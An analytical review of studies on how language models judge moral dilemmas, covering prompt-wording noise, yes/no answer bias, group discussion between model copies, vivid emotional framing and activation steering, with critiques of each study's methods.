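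Changing a model's reasoning setting can cause the same confusion. In *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, Huang gave ten models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google twenty moral dilemmas, none of them the lever or footbridge case. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused nearly all of the 480 requests to rate two dilemmas involving a vet when reasoning was off, but refused none when it had a fixed reasoning budget. Someone comparing the two settings would see verdicts appear when the model reasons, and could easily mistake its greater willingness to answer for a change in its moral view.

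### The same prompt nine days later

GPT-4o endorsed the lever in 30.3% of replies when Himmelreich ran the replication on March 5, 2026. When he sent the same prompt to the same dated version on March 14 for the wording test, the rate was 14%. The first batch had 1,000 replies and the second had 100, so the drop is more than four standard errors, too large to explain by sampling. Pfeffer and colleagues had earlier found a rate of 41.5% with the same version.

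Himmelreich suspects that OpenAI changed a safety filter that runs outside the model. OpenAI's replies include a code identifying the system that served them, which might have shown whether the system had changed, but he had not recorded it. Whatever the cause, the result for the prompt alone shifted by 16 points even though its wording stayed the same. A study that tested a neutral version of a dilemma one week and an emotional version the next could report such a shift as an effect of emotion.

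Other models have been steadier. Huang also repeated identical prompts after an interval. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave the same answer 97.5% of the time after four weeks, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so 98.8% of the time after two weeks. GPT-5.6-Luna, a newer OpenAI model, matched its earlier answers only 85.6% of the time after 3 to 14 days. Yet Luna's average stance over the dilemmas moved by just 0.001 on a scale from −1 to 1, because changes in opposite directions cancelled out. An experiment with only one lever case and one footbridge case can't rely on changes cancelling out in this way.

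### A leaning towards yes or no

In both trolley cases, "yes" means acting and "no" means doing nothing, so a general leaning towards either word would distort the verdicts. GPT-4o-mini may well have such a leaning, since Himmelreich found that it kept answering "yes" to the lever case even in a version that reversed what "yes" and "no" meant.

Other models lean the opposite way. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (Braun, 2025) found that five models, including GPT-4o, leaned towards "no" whether it meant agreement or disagreement. In English, replacing neutral A/B options with yes and no raised the number of negative answers by 31% to 203%, depending on the model. Braun had expected the models to lean towards agreement, as people often do in surveys.

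*OMIT the Action* (Lee, Song and colleagues, 2026) tests for the same leaning in moral dilemmas by wording each one twice, so that "no" leads to opposite outcomes. In one pair, a friend can put down a badly injured deer. In the first version, he is waiting for instructions, and the question is whether you will tell him to go ahead. In the second, he is about to do it, and the question is whether you will stop him. A model that answers "no" both times leaves the deer to suffer in the first version and lets the friend kill it in the second. GPT-4o-mini answered "no" to both versions in 45% of 218 pairs. Gemini 2.0 Flash did so in 6%, but it answered "yes" to both in another 23%.

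These rates are higher than one should expect from ordinary dilemmas, because Lee and colleagues kept only cases on which a model, playing adherents of five ethical theories, gave conflicting answers. Averaged over eight models, double "no" answers made up about 30% of the selected pairs but 17% of pairs sampled from the full set. Since "yes" always meant intervening, the results can't be used to separate a preference for inaction from a preference for the word "no". Either way, a "no" to pushing the man need not be a moral rejection of pushing him. The same is true of the single "no" that Barabadi and colleagues got from each of their models on the footbridge.

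Huang asked whether the model approved of an act, asked separately whether it opposed the act, and swapped the order of the printed options to separate the effect of the words "yes" and "no" from the effect of their position. With reasoning off and "yes" printed first, Claude Sonnet 4.5 endorsed the act with the better total outcome 91 percentage points less often when endorsing it required a "yes" than when it required a "no". Of those 91 points, 70 were due to the word and 21 to its position. Turning on reasoning reduced the difference by 70 points. Newer and larger models were not consistently free of such effects.

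One might hope that subtraction removes the problem, since a leaning towards "no" lowers endorsement of both the lever and the push. It doesn't, because the leaning matters most where the model is undecided. Huang describes the probability of endorsing an act as

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ + m)/s)),

where θ is the model's stance on the act, m is the pull of the question's form, and s measures how gradually the answer changes from no to yes as the stance changes. Take an invented model that strongly favours the lever (θ = 0.8), is exactly undecided about the push (θ = 0) and has s = 0.2. Its moral stance stays fixed and only m changes:

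| Pull of the question's form | Lever | Push | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (m = 0) | 98% | 50% | 48 |
| Towards "no" (m = −0.4) | 88% | 12% | 76 |
| Towards "yes" (m = 0.4) | 100% | 88% | 12 |

A pull of 0.4 is about the largest that Huang could estimate reliably. It widens the gap from 12 points to 76 without any change in how the model weighs personal harm. GPT-4o-mini's swing from 93 points to 8 fits this pattern, since its answers on the lever stay near the ceiling and nearly all the change is in its answers on the push. Nobody has tested whether a yes-no leaning is the reason.

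Free-text answers avoid the difficulty. Huang also told the models to state in their own words what they would do, then used two other models to identify the decision in each reply. Both found a clear decision in 97.5% of replies, and they never assigned opposite decisions to the same reply. The decisions agreed well with the models' ratings of the same dilemmas (median correlation of 0.87).

### How far verdicts move without any added emotion

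The largest measurement of a noise floor uses everyday conflicts rather than trolley problems. For *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, van Nuenen and Sachdeva had one model edit 2,939 Reddit posts and had four other models, from 2024 and 2025, judge who was at fault. In a smaller test, they changed the instructions but not the posts.

| What changed | Verdicts that differed |
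|---|---|
| A sentence removed, or a trivial detail changed or added | 7.5% |
| The story retold from another point of view | 24.3% |
| The explanation requested before the verdict | 22.8% |
| The same instructions moved to the system prompt | 22.5% |
| Instructions and fixed verdict labels removed | 55.0% |

Developers usually put standing instructions in the system prompt, a separate block of text. Moving the instructions there gave the models no new information about the conflict, yet it changed about three times as many verdicts as editing the story did. The 55% is probably too high, because another model sorted free-form advice into the five verdict categories, and two human readers agreed on the category only 66% of the time. Four reasoning models still changed 19.4% of their verdicts overall when the instructions changed.

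Van Nuenen and Sachdeva treat the 7.5% for surface edits as noise, because the models' verdicts varied between runs on 8.3% of unedited posts. But the two figures measure different things. The 8.3% is the share of posts on which three runs were not unanimous, while the 7.5% is the share on which one new verdict differed from the majority of those three runs. Three runs have more chances to produce a stray verdict than one, so if the runs choose between only two verdicts, the 8.3% implies that a single repeat would differ from the majority on roughly 3% to 6% of posts. Surface edits therefore seem to have a small effect of their own. The effect is clearest in GPT-4.1, where verdicts varied between runs on 3.9% of posts but 7.3% changed after surface edits.

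Changes to the answer options can affect a model's verdicts more than changes to the story. *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* (Oh and Demberg, 2025) tested models on dilemmas in which a self-driving car must kill one of two groups. Relabelling the options from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" changed 20% of the answers from Llama 3.1 70B, the largest model in this test. Only 12.6% of its answers stayed the same across all 16 versions of the prompt. The model could follow the task, since with the "Case" labels it chose correctly 99% of the time when one option killed people and the other killed nobody.

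Oh and Demberg's results suggest that the models' answers are unstable mainly in certain dilemmas, which is a narrower claim than their conclusion that the models lack the capacity for moral reasoning in dilemmas. If the model's changes had fallen on dilemmas at random, only about 2% of its answers would have stayed the same across all 16 versions. More did, so the instability must be concentrated in certain dilemmas. A further test counted a dilemma as stable only if three prompts gave the same answer, and random answers would fail this test 75% of the time. When the groups differed only in gender, Llama 3.1 70B failed 70% of the time, but a model or person with no preference between men and women should have no stable answer. When the groups differed only in number, it failed 10% to 21% of the time under six of the seven variations, and 73% under the seventh, which printed the labels in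 reverse order. The preference for saving more lives, which matters for the trolley cases, was therefore much more stable, though a change in layout could still disrupt it.

Repeating a prompt does little to reduce this kind of noise. When Huang had models rate the same dilemmas in different forms, random variation between repeats accounted for about 10% of the variation across forms in the median set-up, and the form of the question accounted for the rest. Pfeffer and colleagues sent 1,000 requests for each case, which gave a very precise estimate of the answer to one wording. They could have learned far more about the models from the same number of requests by sending 100 for each of ten wordings.

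The stability of a verdict depends heavily on the dilemma, so no single noise floor can be subtracted from every result. Across all of van Nuenen and Sachdeva's edits, verdicts that only the other party was at fault changed 8.9% of the time, while verdicts that nobody was at fault changed 54% of the time. Experiments on emotional framing tend to use contested cases, where verdicts have room to move, but neutral edits also move verdicts most in those cases. A noise floor measured on clear-cut stories would be too low for contested ones, and would make their ordinary instability look like an effect of emotion.

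## Personal dilemmas discussed by groups of models

Discussion can change people's verdicts on moral dilemmas. Keshmirian, Deroy and Bahrami found that the answers people agreed on in groups were more utilitarian than the ones they gave individually. People were also less stressed after answering as a group, according to the study's highlights, which Marginal Revolution reprinted in *Many heads are more utilitarian than one* (2021).

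The stress result suggests an emotional explanation. If aversion keeps people from endorsing a push off the footbridge, and being in a group eases that aversion, groups should accept more harm than individuals do. Sharing responsibility for the decision might have the same effect. But discussion left people's individual judgments unchanged, so some members had agreed to a group verdict they did not personally hold, which psychologists call normative conformity. In *Moral-dilemma judgments by individuals and groups*, Rokosz, Białek and colleagues (2025) used a computational model to separate possible causes, and traced the shift mainly to groups' greater sensitivity to consequences.

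### Six models, alone and in discussion

Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues (2025), in *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One*, looked for the same shift in GPT-4.1 and five models with downloadable weights: Llama 3.3, Gemma 3, Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and QwQ. The main dilemmas came from Greene's personal and impersonal sets.

In the solo condition, a model read a dilemma, wrote a private argument and rated the decision from 1 (completely unacceptable) to 7 (completely acceptable). In the group condition, two or three copies of the model discussed the dilemma for six rounds, giving a rating with each message. Each copy then wrote a private argument and a final rating, on the understanding that the others would not see it. Only 0.57% of about 51,000 ratings were unusable, so refusals can't account for much of the results.

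Discussion raised the ratings of personal harms in all six models. The table gives each shift as an estimate b from an ordinal regression, meaning that discussion multiplies the odds of a rating above any given point on the scale by e^b. The last column illustrates each estimate with an invented dilemma that a model working alone rates 4 or higher 30% of the time.

| Model | Estimate b | Rated 4 or higher after discussion |
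|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 1.65 | 69% |
| Qwen3 | 1.23 | 59% |
| Llama 3.3 | 0.80 | 49% |
| QwQ | 0.69 | 46% |
| Qwen2.5 | 0.68 | 46% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.57 | 43% |

GPT-4.1's shift was statistically clear only in groups larger than two. With the six models pooled, Keshmirian and colleagues estimated a shift of 0.64 for personal dilemmas and −0.02 for impersonal ones, so discussion narrowed the gap between the two. Triads shifted no more than pairs (0.55 against 0.74), although one might expect a larger group to dilute responsibility more.

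Working alone, the models gave personal harms average ratings between 2.66 (GPT-4.1) and 3.56 (QwQ), all on the unacceptable side of the scale. A rise from these averages may only make a model's verdict less negative, so calling it "utilitarian" needs some care.

The shift is also less specific to personal harm than the pooled figures suggest. On another set of dilemmas, groups gave more utilitarian ratings both to killing one person to save many and to sacrifices in which nobody dies. A third set contrasted harmful actions with harmful omissions, and there the models went different ways. Discussion made Qwen3 more accepting of harmful actions (1.59) and Qwen2.5 less so (−1.23), with no clear change in GPT-4.1, Gemma 3 or Llama 3.3. For omissions, the ratings fell in GPT-4.1 and Gemma 3 but rose in Qwen2.5. (QwQ's reported estimate for actions is identical to Qwen3's, down to the standard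 error, so one of the two may be a copying mistake.)

### Two agents with the same verdict

Keshmirian and colleagues used scenarios designed for the CNI model to find out why groups become more accepting, since higher ratings alone do not show the reason. The model separates sensitivity to consequences (C), sensitivity to moral norms (N) and a general preference for inaction (I). This kind of analysis had traced the human shift to a change in sensitivity to consequences.

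The model treats a choice as a series of chances. With probability C, the agent takes the option with the better total outcome. Otherwise, with probability N, the agent does what the norm demands. If neither consequences nor norms settle the matter, the agent does nothing with probability I and acts with probability 1 − I. In the footbridge case, where pushing has the better outcome but breaks a norm, the probability of pushing is

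C + (1 − C)(1 − N)(1 − I).

Take two invented agents. Agent A cares about outcomes and norms (C = 0.6, N = 0.5, I = 0.5). Agent B ignores both and simply tends to act (C = 0, N = 0, I = 0.3). Each would push the man 70% of the time, so the footbridge case can't distinguish them. The CNI model therefore adds three other kinds of case:

| Outcome of acting | The norm | Agent A acts | Agent B acts |
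|---|---|---|---|
| Better | Calls for acting | 90% | 70% |
| Better | Forbids acting (footbridge) | 70% | 70% |
| Worse | Calls for acting | 30% | 70% |
| Worse | Forbids acting | 10% | 70% |

The same ambiguity affects a group shift. Suppose discussion raises Agent A's rate of pushing from 70% to 80%. This could result from a rise in C to 0.73 or from a fall in either N or I to zero. The bottom row helps distinguish these explanations. If C had risen, Agent A's rate of acting there would fall to 7%, whereas if Agent A had lost either the norm or the preference for inaction, the rate would double to 20%.

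### Why the model groups shifted

When Keshmirian and colleagues pooled the models, discussion significantly raised the ratings in only one kind of CNI scenario, where acting has the better outcome and respects the norm (p = 0.045). They interpreted this as greater sensitivity to consequences, which would match the human result. This is weak evidence for that interpretation, because in the CNI model a rise in C, the sensitivity to consequences, always increases acting in footbridge-type cases at least as much as in cases where the norm and the outcome agree. For Agent A, the increases are 10 points and 3 points respectively. A shift that appears only where the norm and the outcome agree could equally reflect greater sensitivity to norms or a weaker preference for inaction.

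Group discussion affected the models differently. GPT-4.1 became more accepting of breaking a norm when doing so had the better outcome. Llama 3.3 did too, but its groups also became more favourable to decisions with the worst overall outcomes, which greater sensitivity to consequences can't explain. Keshmirian and colleagues conclude that people in groups focus more on outcomes, while model groups vary, with some becoming less sensitive to norms and others more impartial.

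The evidence for impartiality comes from the Oxford Utilitarianism Scale, a questionnaire that measures equal concern for everyone separately from willingness to harm some people for the greater good. Keshmirian and colleagues report that discussion increased equal concern, but their estimates for equal concern are negative in five of the six models, while those for willingness to harm are positive in five. If a positive number means that groups agreed more, as it does for the personal dilemmas, discussion made most of the models less impartial and more tolerant of harm. If the signs are reversed, the reported increase in equal concern holds. It would be unwise to rely on the impartiality finding until someone establishes what the signs mean.

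### Less disgust in the arguments

Keshmirian and colleagues also ran the arguments through two classifiers, programs that label the emotion a text expresses. The first classifier labelled 39% of solo arguments as disgust, 37% as neutral and 20% as fear. In groups, disgust fell to 19%, neutral rose to 51% and fear rose to 24%. The second classifier labelled most arguments neutral in both conditions, but approval rose from 12% in solo arguments to 33% in groups.

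The drop in disgust appears to resemble the pattern in humans, who find such decisions somewhat less distressing in a group. Keshmirian and colleagues describe the change as a move from disgust to fear, but neutral language seems to have replaced far more of the lost disgust than fear did. Any increase in fear would also be hard to reconcile with the lower anxiety of human groups.

It is also unclear whether the change in language led to the change in verdict or followed from it, since a writer who condemns an act less will use fewer words of disgust. Some of the added approval may have nothing to do with the harm. In the one discussion that the researchers reproduce in full, nearly every message after the first opens by praising the other agent.

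Other features of the language predicted the ratings poorly. Arguments that focused on harm were associated with lower ratings, but the correlations were only −0.16 to −0.19, so harm language accounted for less than 4% of the variation. Concrete wording, which might make a victim's suffering more vivid, had almost no relation to the ratings.

### Copies agreeing with each other

The reproduced discussion concerns a parent in wartime. The parent must choose which of their two children an enemy doctor will subject to fatal experiments, and if the parent refuses, the doctor will experiment on both. The first agent initially rates choosing a child at 2 and the second at 3. Their next ratings are 4 and 5, and both rate it at 6 by the end of the discussion. The first agent then rates it at 7 in private.

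Neither agent learns a new fact during the discussion. The second introduces the phrase "moral resilience", both then repeat it in message after message, and each treats the other's higher rating as a reason to raise its own. They also rely heavily on duress and on sympathy for the parent, which are reasons to excuse the choice. As the ratings climb, they pay less attention to the argument that one child survives. Much of their reasoning is therefore not utilitarian, even though their verdicts become more utilitarian by the usual definition. One discussion can't establish how common this is. Human readers also judged how utilitarian a sample of the arguments were, and for personal dilemmas their scores correlated at 0.53 with the models' ratings. That correlation is moderate, so other reasons could explain much of the variation in the ratings.

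Conformity between copies could therefore explain much of the shift, but not all of it. Two agents that moved towards each other from 2 and 3 would meet at about 2.5, so something else must push the ratings up. Long discussions may produce qualifications, which pull extreme ratings towards the middle of the scale. Ratings of personal harms start low and would rise, while ratings of impersonal harms may start nearer the middle and would change little. That would produce the main result without any process specific to personal harm, although the ratings in the wartime discussion went well past the middle.

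The private ratings are also evidence against a close parallel with people. Human groups agreed on more utilitarian verdicts, but their members' own judgments did not change. In the models, the private ratings given after the discussion rose. However, a model's private rating is less independent of the discussion than a person's, because the prompt for the final rating contains the whole discussion, including the model's own earlier scores, and the model will tend to stay consistent with them.

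The instructions also differed between the conditions. Only the group prompt set consensus as the goal and invited the model to adjust its opinion, so the instructions alone might change a verdict before any discussion. *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate* (2025) tests this on a different task, assigning blame in 1,000 everyday conflicts. GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave much the same spread of verdicts alone as in the opening round of a debate. Gemini 2.0 Flash's verdicts differed, apparently because of the debate instructions. This is weak evidence that the instructions alone did not change GPT-4.1's verdicts in the group experiment, and the other five models in that experiment were not tested.

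In one of three follow-up experiments that bear on conformity, Keshmirian and colleagues varied which models were paired. Pairs of the same model shifted towards accepting the harm (0.29), but pairs of different models shifted against it (−0.30). This reversal suggests that sharing a decision is not enough to make models more permissive. Copies of one model may instead reinforce each other's arguments because they are likely to find the same ones persuasive. Pairs of different sizes complicate this account, since their estimate was the largest of all (1.40). Papernotes' *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One*, an unofficial summary, describes that result as a reversal towards rejecting harm, which doesn't fit its positive sign.

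In another follow-up, agents were told how to reason. Two agents instructed to follow moral rules still became more utilitarian over the discussion (0.38), which would not be expected if like-minded agents merely strengthened each other's starting position. When one agent followed rules and the other maximised outcomes, the pair moved towards rejecting the harm (−0.32), so the agent arguing for outcomes must have shifted more. Discussion evidently does not inherently make models more utilitarian.

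The most direct control replaced the group with a single model that repeatedly criticised and revised its own argument. According to Papernotes, the shift disappeared, which suggests that extra reasoning alone does not cause it. This fits the weak effect of reasoning modes on single models. But self-criticism also asks a model to look for faults, whereas the copies in the wartime example mostly complimented each other. A tighter control would give a model the same messages twice, once labelled as another agent's and once as its own notes. If the ratings rose equally under both labels, the content of the messages, rather than the presence of a group, would explain the shift.

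## Rule-breaking dilemmas with vivid suffering added

Vivid description allows a more controlled test than the lever and footbridge cases, because a researcher can keep the act the same and add a few words about what someone feels. The predicted effect depends on whose pain is described, since most dilemmas include both someone the agent would harm and people the agent would save. Describing the victim's pain gives readers a reason to oppose the act, and describing the pain it would relieve gives them a reason to support it.

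### Whose suffering the text describes

In *Principled moral sentiment and the flexibility of moral judgment and decision making*, Bartels (2008) gave 71 students 14 dilemmas in which six people will die unless the agent harms one. Each student saw roughly a third of the dilemmas in a standard version, a third with a vivid description of the harm, and a third with 20 people at risk instead of six. In one dilemma, the agent can smother a crying baby to keep soldiers from finding a hidden group. The vivid version adds that the baby is writhing and struggling desperately to breathe.

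On a scale from 0 (a firm no) to 1 (a firm yes), the students' willingness to do the harm averaged 0.45 for standard dilemmas, 0.37 for vivid ones and 0.54 when more lives were at stake. Vivid detail about the harm produced more non-utilitarian verdicts, as dual-process theory predicts. Students who relied more on deliberation than on intuition gave more utilitarian answers, and this correlation was stronger for vivid dilemmas (0.47) than for standard ones (0.20).

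The effect was uneven, as half of the dilemmas show:

| Dilemma | Standard | Vivid | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hostages | 0.53 | 0.19 | −0.34 |
| Life raft | 0.56 | 0.31 | −0.25 |
| Soldiers | 0.58 | 0.43 | −0.15 |
| Lever | 0.73 | 0.65 | −0.08 |
| Crying baby | 0.53 | 0.49 | −0.04 |
| Footbridge | 0.10 | 0.16 | +0.06 |
| Plane crash | 0.07 | 0.18 | +0.11 |

The first two rows account for nearly two thirds of the net drop across all 14 dilemmas. Without them, the average falls by only about 0.03. Only about 24 students read each version of each dilemma, so no single row is reliable. But the overall effect clearly depends on which dilemmas a researcher picks. In the footbridge and plane-crash cases, few students would sacrifice anyone even in the standard version, so vivid detail could not lower the ratings much.

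Later experiments added the same vivid detail about either the people who would be saved or the person who would be sacrificed. In the lever case, one version said that the five workers would see the trolley coming, be unable to escape and die in agony. Another said the same about the single worker. The 303 participants found these versions about equally emotional, and more emotional than a neutral one. However, they accepted the sacrifice more readily when the detail was about the five workers, and less readily when it was about the single worker.

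The effect depended on what participants had done just before. It was clear among those who had weighed up an unresolved personal problem and absent among those who had planned the steps of a project. In a control group that had listed its mealtimes, it was only a trend (p = 0.098). A second experiment with 108 people again found that the preceding task mattered. The evidence for the direction of the effect is therefore better than the evidence that vivid wording has much influence under ordinary conditions.

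### The hostage case and its variants

In *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, Adrian Sauter and Mona Schirmer gave 22 instruction-tuned models dilemmas with vivid detail about the suffering that breaking a rule would relieve. They expected this detail to make rule-breaking more acceptable. The dilemmas come from MoralChoice, a set of short invented cases in which one of two options breaks a common moral rule, such as "Do not kill" or "Do not break the law". These cases are much less famous than the trolley problem, so the models are less likely to have learned stock answers to them.

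Sauter and Schirmer had GPT-4o write the variants, then reviewed them by hand. They ended up with 302 base dilemmas and 138 emotional variants, along with 269 variants that spell out the good consequences of breaking the rule and 178 in which the person who benefits is close to the agent. The hostage case has all three:

| Version | What the model reads |
|---|---|
| Base | A criminal gang is holding a group of hostages at an unknown place. Killing the gang's leader is the only way to save them. |
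| Emotional | The same text, with "their terrified screams and desperate pleas for help breaking through the recording" added. |
| Consequences | The same text, with a clause saying that the killing "could prevent innocent deaths and further crimes by the gang". |
| Relationship | The same text, with the agent's family in place of the hostages. |

In every version, the model chooses between killing the leader and refusing to kill him.

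The first measure, the marginal action likelihood (MAL), is the probability that a model picks the option that breaks the rule, averaged over the three question forms. If p₁, p₂ and p₃ are the shares of rule-breaking answers under each form, then

MAL = (p₁ + p₂ + p₃) / 3.

The second measure, the contextual preference shift (CPS), is the verdict shift between two versions of a dilemma:

CPS = MAL(variant) − MAL(base).

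A "flip" means that the MAL crosses 0.5, so the model's preferred option changes. If a model's MAL rises from 0.20 in the base version to 0.32 in the emotional one, the CPS is 0.12, but there is no flip because the model still usually keeps the rule. A rise from 0.45 to 0.57 has the same CPS, but the verdict flips. With 60 answers per version, each rise amounts to about seven more answers in favour of breaking the rule.

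Flip rates can therefore make an undecided model look more responsive than a decisive one. To help tell the two apart, Sauter and Schirmer also counted how many base dilemmas each model left close to 0.5. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4.1 had few such dilemmas but often flipped when given emotional detail or stated consequences, so their flips must have involved larger shifts.

Refusals can distort both measures. When a model never gave a usable answer to one question form, Sauter and Schirmer set its share for that form to 0.5. A model that refused one form of the base dilemma but kept the rule in every other answer to both versions would therefore have a CPS of about −0.17, even though it never changed a verdict. Refusals and other unusable replies made up less than 5% of answers for most models, so this can't explain the main results. But Llama 2 7B had far more of them, which makes its figures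 hard to interpret.

### How far models and people moved

In the base dilemmas, 19 of the 22 models usually kept the rule. Each kind of variant pushed nearly all of them towards breaking it, mostly by 0.05 to 0.15. For comparison, 132 people judged 20 of the dilemmas, and each person saw one version of each.

| Detail added | Models' average shift | People's average shift (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
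| Consequences | 0.10 | 0.083 (0.04 to 0.13) |
| Emotion | 0.06 | 0.105 (0.04 to 0.18) |
| Relationship | 0.05 | 0.122 (0.05 to 0.19) |

The model column covers the 108 dilemmas that have all three variants, and weights each developer's published average by its number of models.

Stated consequences influenced the models most, while relationships influenced people most, followed by emotion. Sauter and Schirmer suggest that models respond to justifications written out in the text, while people respond more to cues that work on intuition. That may be right, but the three human intervals overlap so much that their order could easily change in a larger survey. Unlike the models, people were also told to follow their gut feeling, which may have strengthened the influence of emotion and relationships.

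The direction of the emotional effect is better supported, since vivid suffering made both people and models more willing to break the rule. The models' average shift was about 60% of the human average, although the two averages cover different dilemmas. For the four rules in the survey (killing, freedom, the law and duty), the models' average emotional shifts were between 0.05 and 0.09, all below the human average but within its interval.

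Unlike most of the other models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 responded more strongly to emotion and relationships than to consequences. GPT-5.1, the newest OpenAI model tested, had an average emotional shift of only 0.037, and newer models from OpenAI and Anthropic generally shifted less than older ones. Switching on reasoning reduced the shift only slightly, from 0.037 to 0.031 in GPT-5.1 and from 0.068 to 0.063 in Qwen3 8B. One would expect a larger drop if the shift came from something like a quick emotional reaction that deliberation can override.

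Sauter and Schirmer also conclude that a model's sensitivity is independent of how strictly it keeps rules in the base dilemmas. They fitted a line predicting each model's average MAL in the emotional variants from its average in the base versions. A slope of 1 would mean every model shifts by the same amount. The estimated slope was 0.87, with an interval from 0.72 to 1.02, which barely includes 1. The fitted line implies a shift of about 0.08 for a model that starts at 0.3 but 0.055 for one that starts at 0.5. Stricter models may well shift more, but 22 models are too few to establish whether they do.

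### Do the same dilemmas move models and people?

A model's average shift can match people's even when the emotional detail shifts their verdicts on different dilemmas. Sauter and Schirmer therefore ranked the 20 surveyed dilemmas by how much the detail shifted people's verdicts, did the same for each model, and correlated the rankings. Their main table lists one well-matched model from each of six developers, with correlations from −0.118 for Llama 3.1 70B to 0.608 for OpenHermes 2.5, a fine-tuned version of Mistral 7B. Across all 22 models, the lowest correlation was −0.333 and the median was about 0.14.

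With 20 dilemmas, a correlation between −0.45 and 0.45 (roughly ±1.96/√19) can't be distinguished from zero. Only OpenHermes and GPT-4o-mini, at 0.497, exceed 0.45. If none of the 22 models tracked people's responses, we would still expect about one to fall outside this range by chance. So there is little evidence that emotional detail affects models on the same dilemmas where it affects people.

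There is also little evidence that it doesn't, because the human figures are noisy too. If the 132 people were evenly divided among the four versions, about 33 judged each version of each dilemma. The difference between two percentages from groups of that size has a standard error of about 12 points, more than the average emotional shift of 10.5 points. The published effect size implies that the measured human shifts had a standard deviation of about 15 points across dilemmas, so more than half of their variance could be sampling error. Even a model that perfectly matched people's true sensitivities would then be expected to reach a correlation of only 0.6 or 0.7. The result for OpenHermes could therefore reflect either a close match to people or chance.

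Surveying people on all 138 emotional variants would lower the threshold from 0.45 to about 0.17. Recruiting 400 people per version would cut the standard error of each human shift to about 3.5 points.

For now, the comparison rests partly on individual cases. In a dilemma about banning a controversial user from a social media platform, adding "sleepless nights and anxiety" completely reversed the verdicts of some GPT-4-series and Claude models. In dilemmas about assisted death, descriptions of agony changed people's verdicts but had little effect on those of most models. When a case contained an explicit command, such as a military order to stand down while civilians were in danger, every kind of added detail shifted people's verdicts considerably but barely changed the models' verdicts. Sauter and Schirmer attribute these last two differences to safety training and to training that rewards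 following instructions, which is plausible, but they did not test either explanation.

### Vividness and information

It is hard to make suffering more vivid without also making it seem worse. The emotional version of the hostage case adds a recording on which the hostages are conscious and terrified. Even someone who felt nothing, but who tried to weigh everyone's suffering accurately, should find the case for rescuing them stronger than in the base version. The human experiments have the same problem. Bartels's vivid version specifies how much the baby suffers, which his standard version leaves open.

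Some of the model results fit the idea that emotional detail works as information. Among rules with more than a handful of emotional variants, "Do not kill" had the smallest average emotional shift (0.047) and "Do not deprive of freedom" the largest (0.090). When lives are already at stake, a description of distress may add little to what the reader knows. Stating the consequences did shift verdicts on killing, by 0.101. Safety training might also explain this pattern, if it makes models less responsive to emotional appeals to kill but not to arguments about outcomes.

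Other cases suggest that the wording itself matters. Sauter and Schirmer report that when emotional details merely repeated what a life-and-death crisis already implied, people's verdicts hardly changed, while models' verdicts often did. If the details added no information, the models must have been responding to the words. However, people often endorsed one option almost unanimously from the start, which left little room for change, while the models started out more cautious.

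A better experiment would state the same facts both plainly and vividly. The MAL values below are invented.

| Version of the hostage case | MAL |
|---|---|
| Base | 0.30 |
| Adds a dull detail about the hostages, as long as the emotional one | 0.32 |
| Says plainly that a recording confirms the hostages are in severe distress | 0.40 |
| Describes the screams on the recording | 0.42 |

The middle rows show that extra text accounts for 0.02 of the 0.12 shift between the first and last rows, information about the distress for 0.08, and vividness for 0.02. A researcher who compared only the first and last rows might attribute the whole shift to emotion.

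The comparison works only if the last two versions convey the same amount of suffering. To check this, the researcher could ask other readers, and the model in a separate session, to estimate how badly the hostages are suffering, then revise the plain version until the estimates match. Another version could describe the gang leader's death just as vividly. If vividness affects the model as it affects people, this should make the model less likely to choose killing him. If the model became more likely to choose it, it would probably be reacting to dramatic language in general.

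The experiments that described an agonising death on one side or the other of the lever case meet part of this standard. Verdicts moved in opposite directions depending on which side had the agonising death, so a general reaction to emotional text can't explain the shifts. But an agonising death is worse than a painless one, so the models could still have been responding to the added information about suffering rather than to the emotional wording.

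The version with a dull detail is needed because the emotional variants are longer than the base dilemmas, averaging 49 words compared with 36. Sauter and Schirmer acknowledge that they had no morally irrelevant rewordings for comparison, so their study doesn't show how much verdicts shift from rewording alone. Length can't explain all the shifts they found, since the relationship variants are only one or two words longer than the base dilemmas and still moved verdicts by about 0.05. But it could explain some of the emotional shift, because any added sentence about the hostages makes them more prominent.

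### Raising and lowering the sensitivity

Sauter and Schirmer also tried to control these shifts inside Llama 3.1 8B, using activation steering. As a model processes text, each of its layers produces lists of numbers called activations. They recorded the activations at the end of a base dilemma and at the end of its emotional variant, then subtracted the base activations from the emotional ones. This should remove what the two texts share and leave the effect of the emotional detail.

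They averaged these differences over 106 dilemmas to obtain a single direction,

s = Σ wᵢ (variant activationsᵢ − base activationsᵢ) / Σ wᵢ,

where the weight wᵢ is the rise in the probability of breaking the rule. Dilemmas in which the detail had no effect, or made the model keep the rule more often, got a weight of zero. The researchers then added α times s to the activations while the model read new dilemmas, and rescaled the result to its original size. A positive α should strengthen the effect of the emotional detail, and a negative one should weaken it.

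On 32 dilemmas that they had kept out of the average, each unit of α raised the emotional shift by about 0.026. The fitted line gives a shift of about 0.15 at the strongest positive setting (α = 5) and −0.11 at the strongest negative one (α = −5). At the negative setting, the model was therefore less willing to break the rule in the emotional version than in the base dilemma.

Unlike steering towards a named emotion such as anger, this method learns its direction from pairs of dilemmas and gives more weight to pairs in which the model moved towards breaking the rule. The direction may therefore partly represent breaking the rule, whatever the reason. Adding it to base dilemmas, which contain no emotional detail, raised rule-breaking by 0.028 per unit, almost the same rate. Sauter and Schirmer describe this as simulating the emotional variant, but a general push towards breaking the rule would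 have the same effect. Dilemmas in which the vivid suffering is a reason to keep the rule could distinguish these explanations, because greater sensitivity to suffering should make the model keep the rule more often, while a general push would make it break the rule more often.

The side effects also suggest that the direction affects more than the response to emotional detail. Sauter and Schirmer report that steering lowered scores by only one to three percentage points on two tests of general ability and one of moral judgment. But the moral score averages five parts, which obscures much of the drop on the "commonsense" part, where accuracy fell from 71% to 59% when they suppressed the emotional direction most strongly. On two other parts, the model scored about 50% at every setting, roughly the result of guessing between two options, so those parts could hardly show any damage.

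### Dilemmas shown as pictures

Pictures are another way to make a harm vivid. In WGBH's *Why Mental Pictures Can Sway Your Moral Judgment* (2012), Greene suggests that people who read a dilemma may first picture the event it describes, then respond emotionally to the picture.

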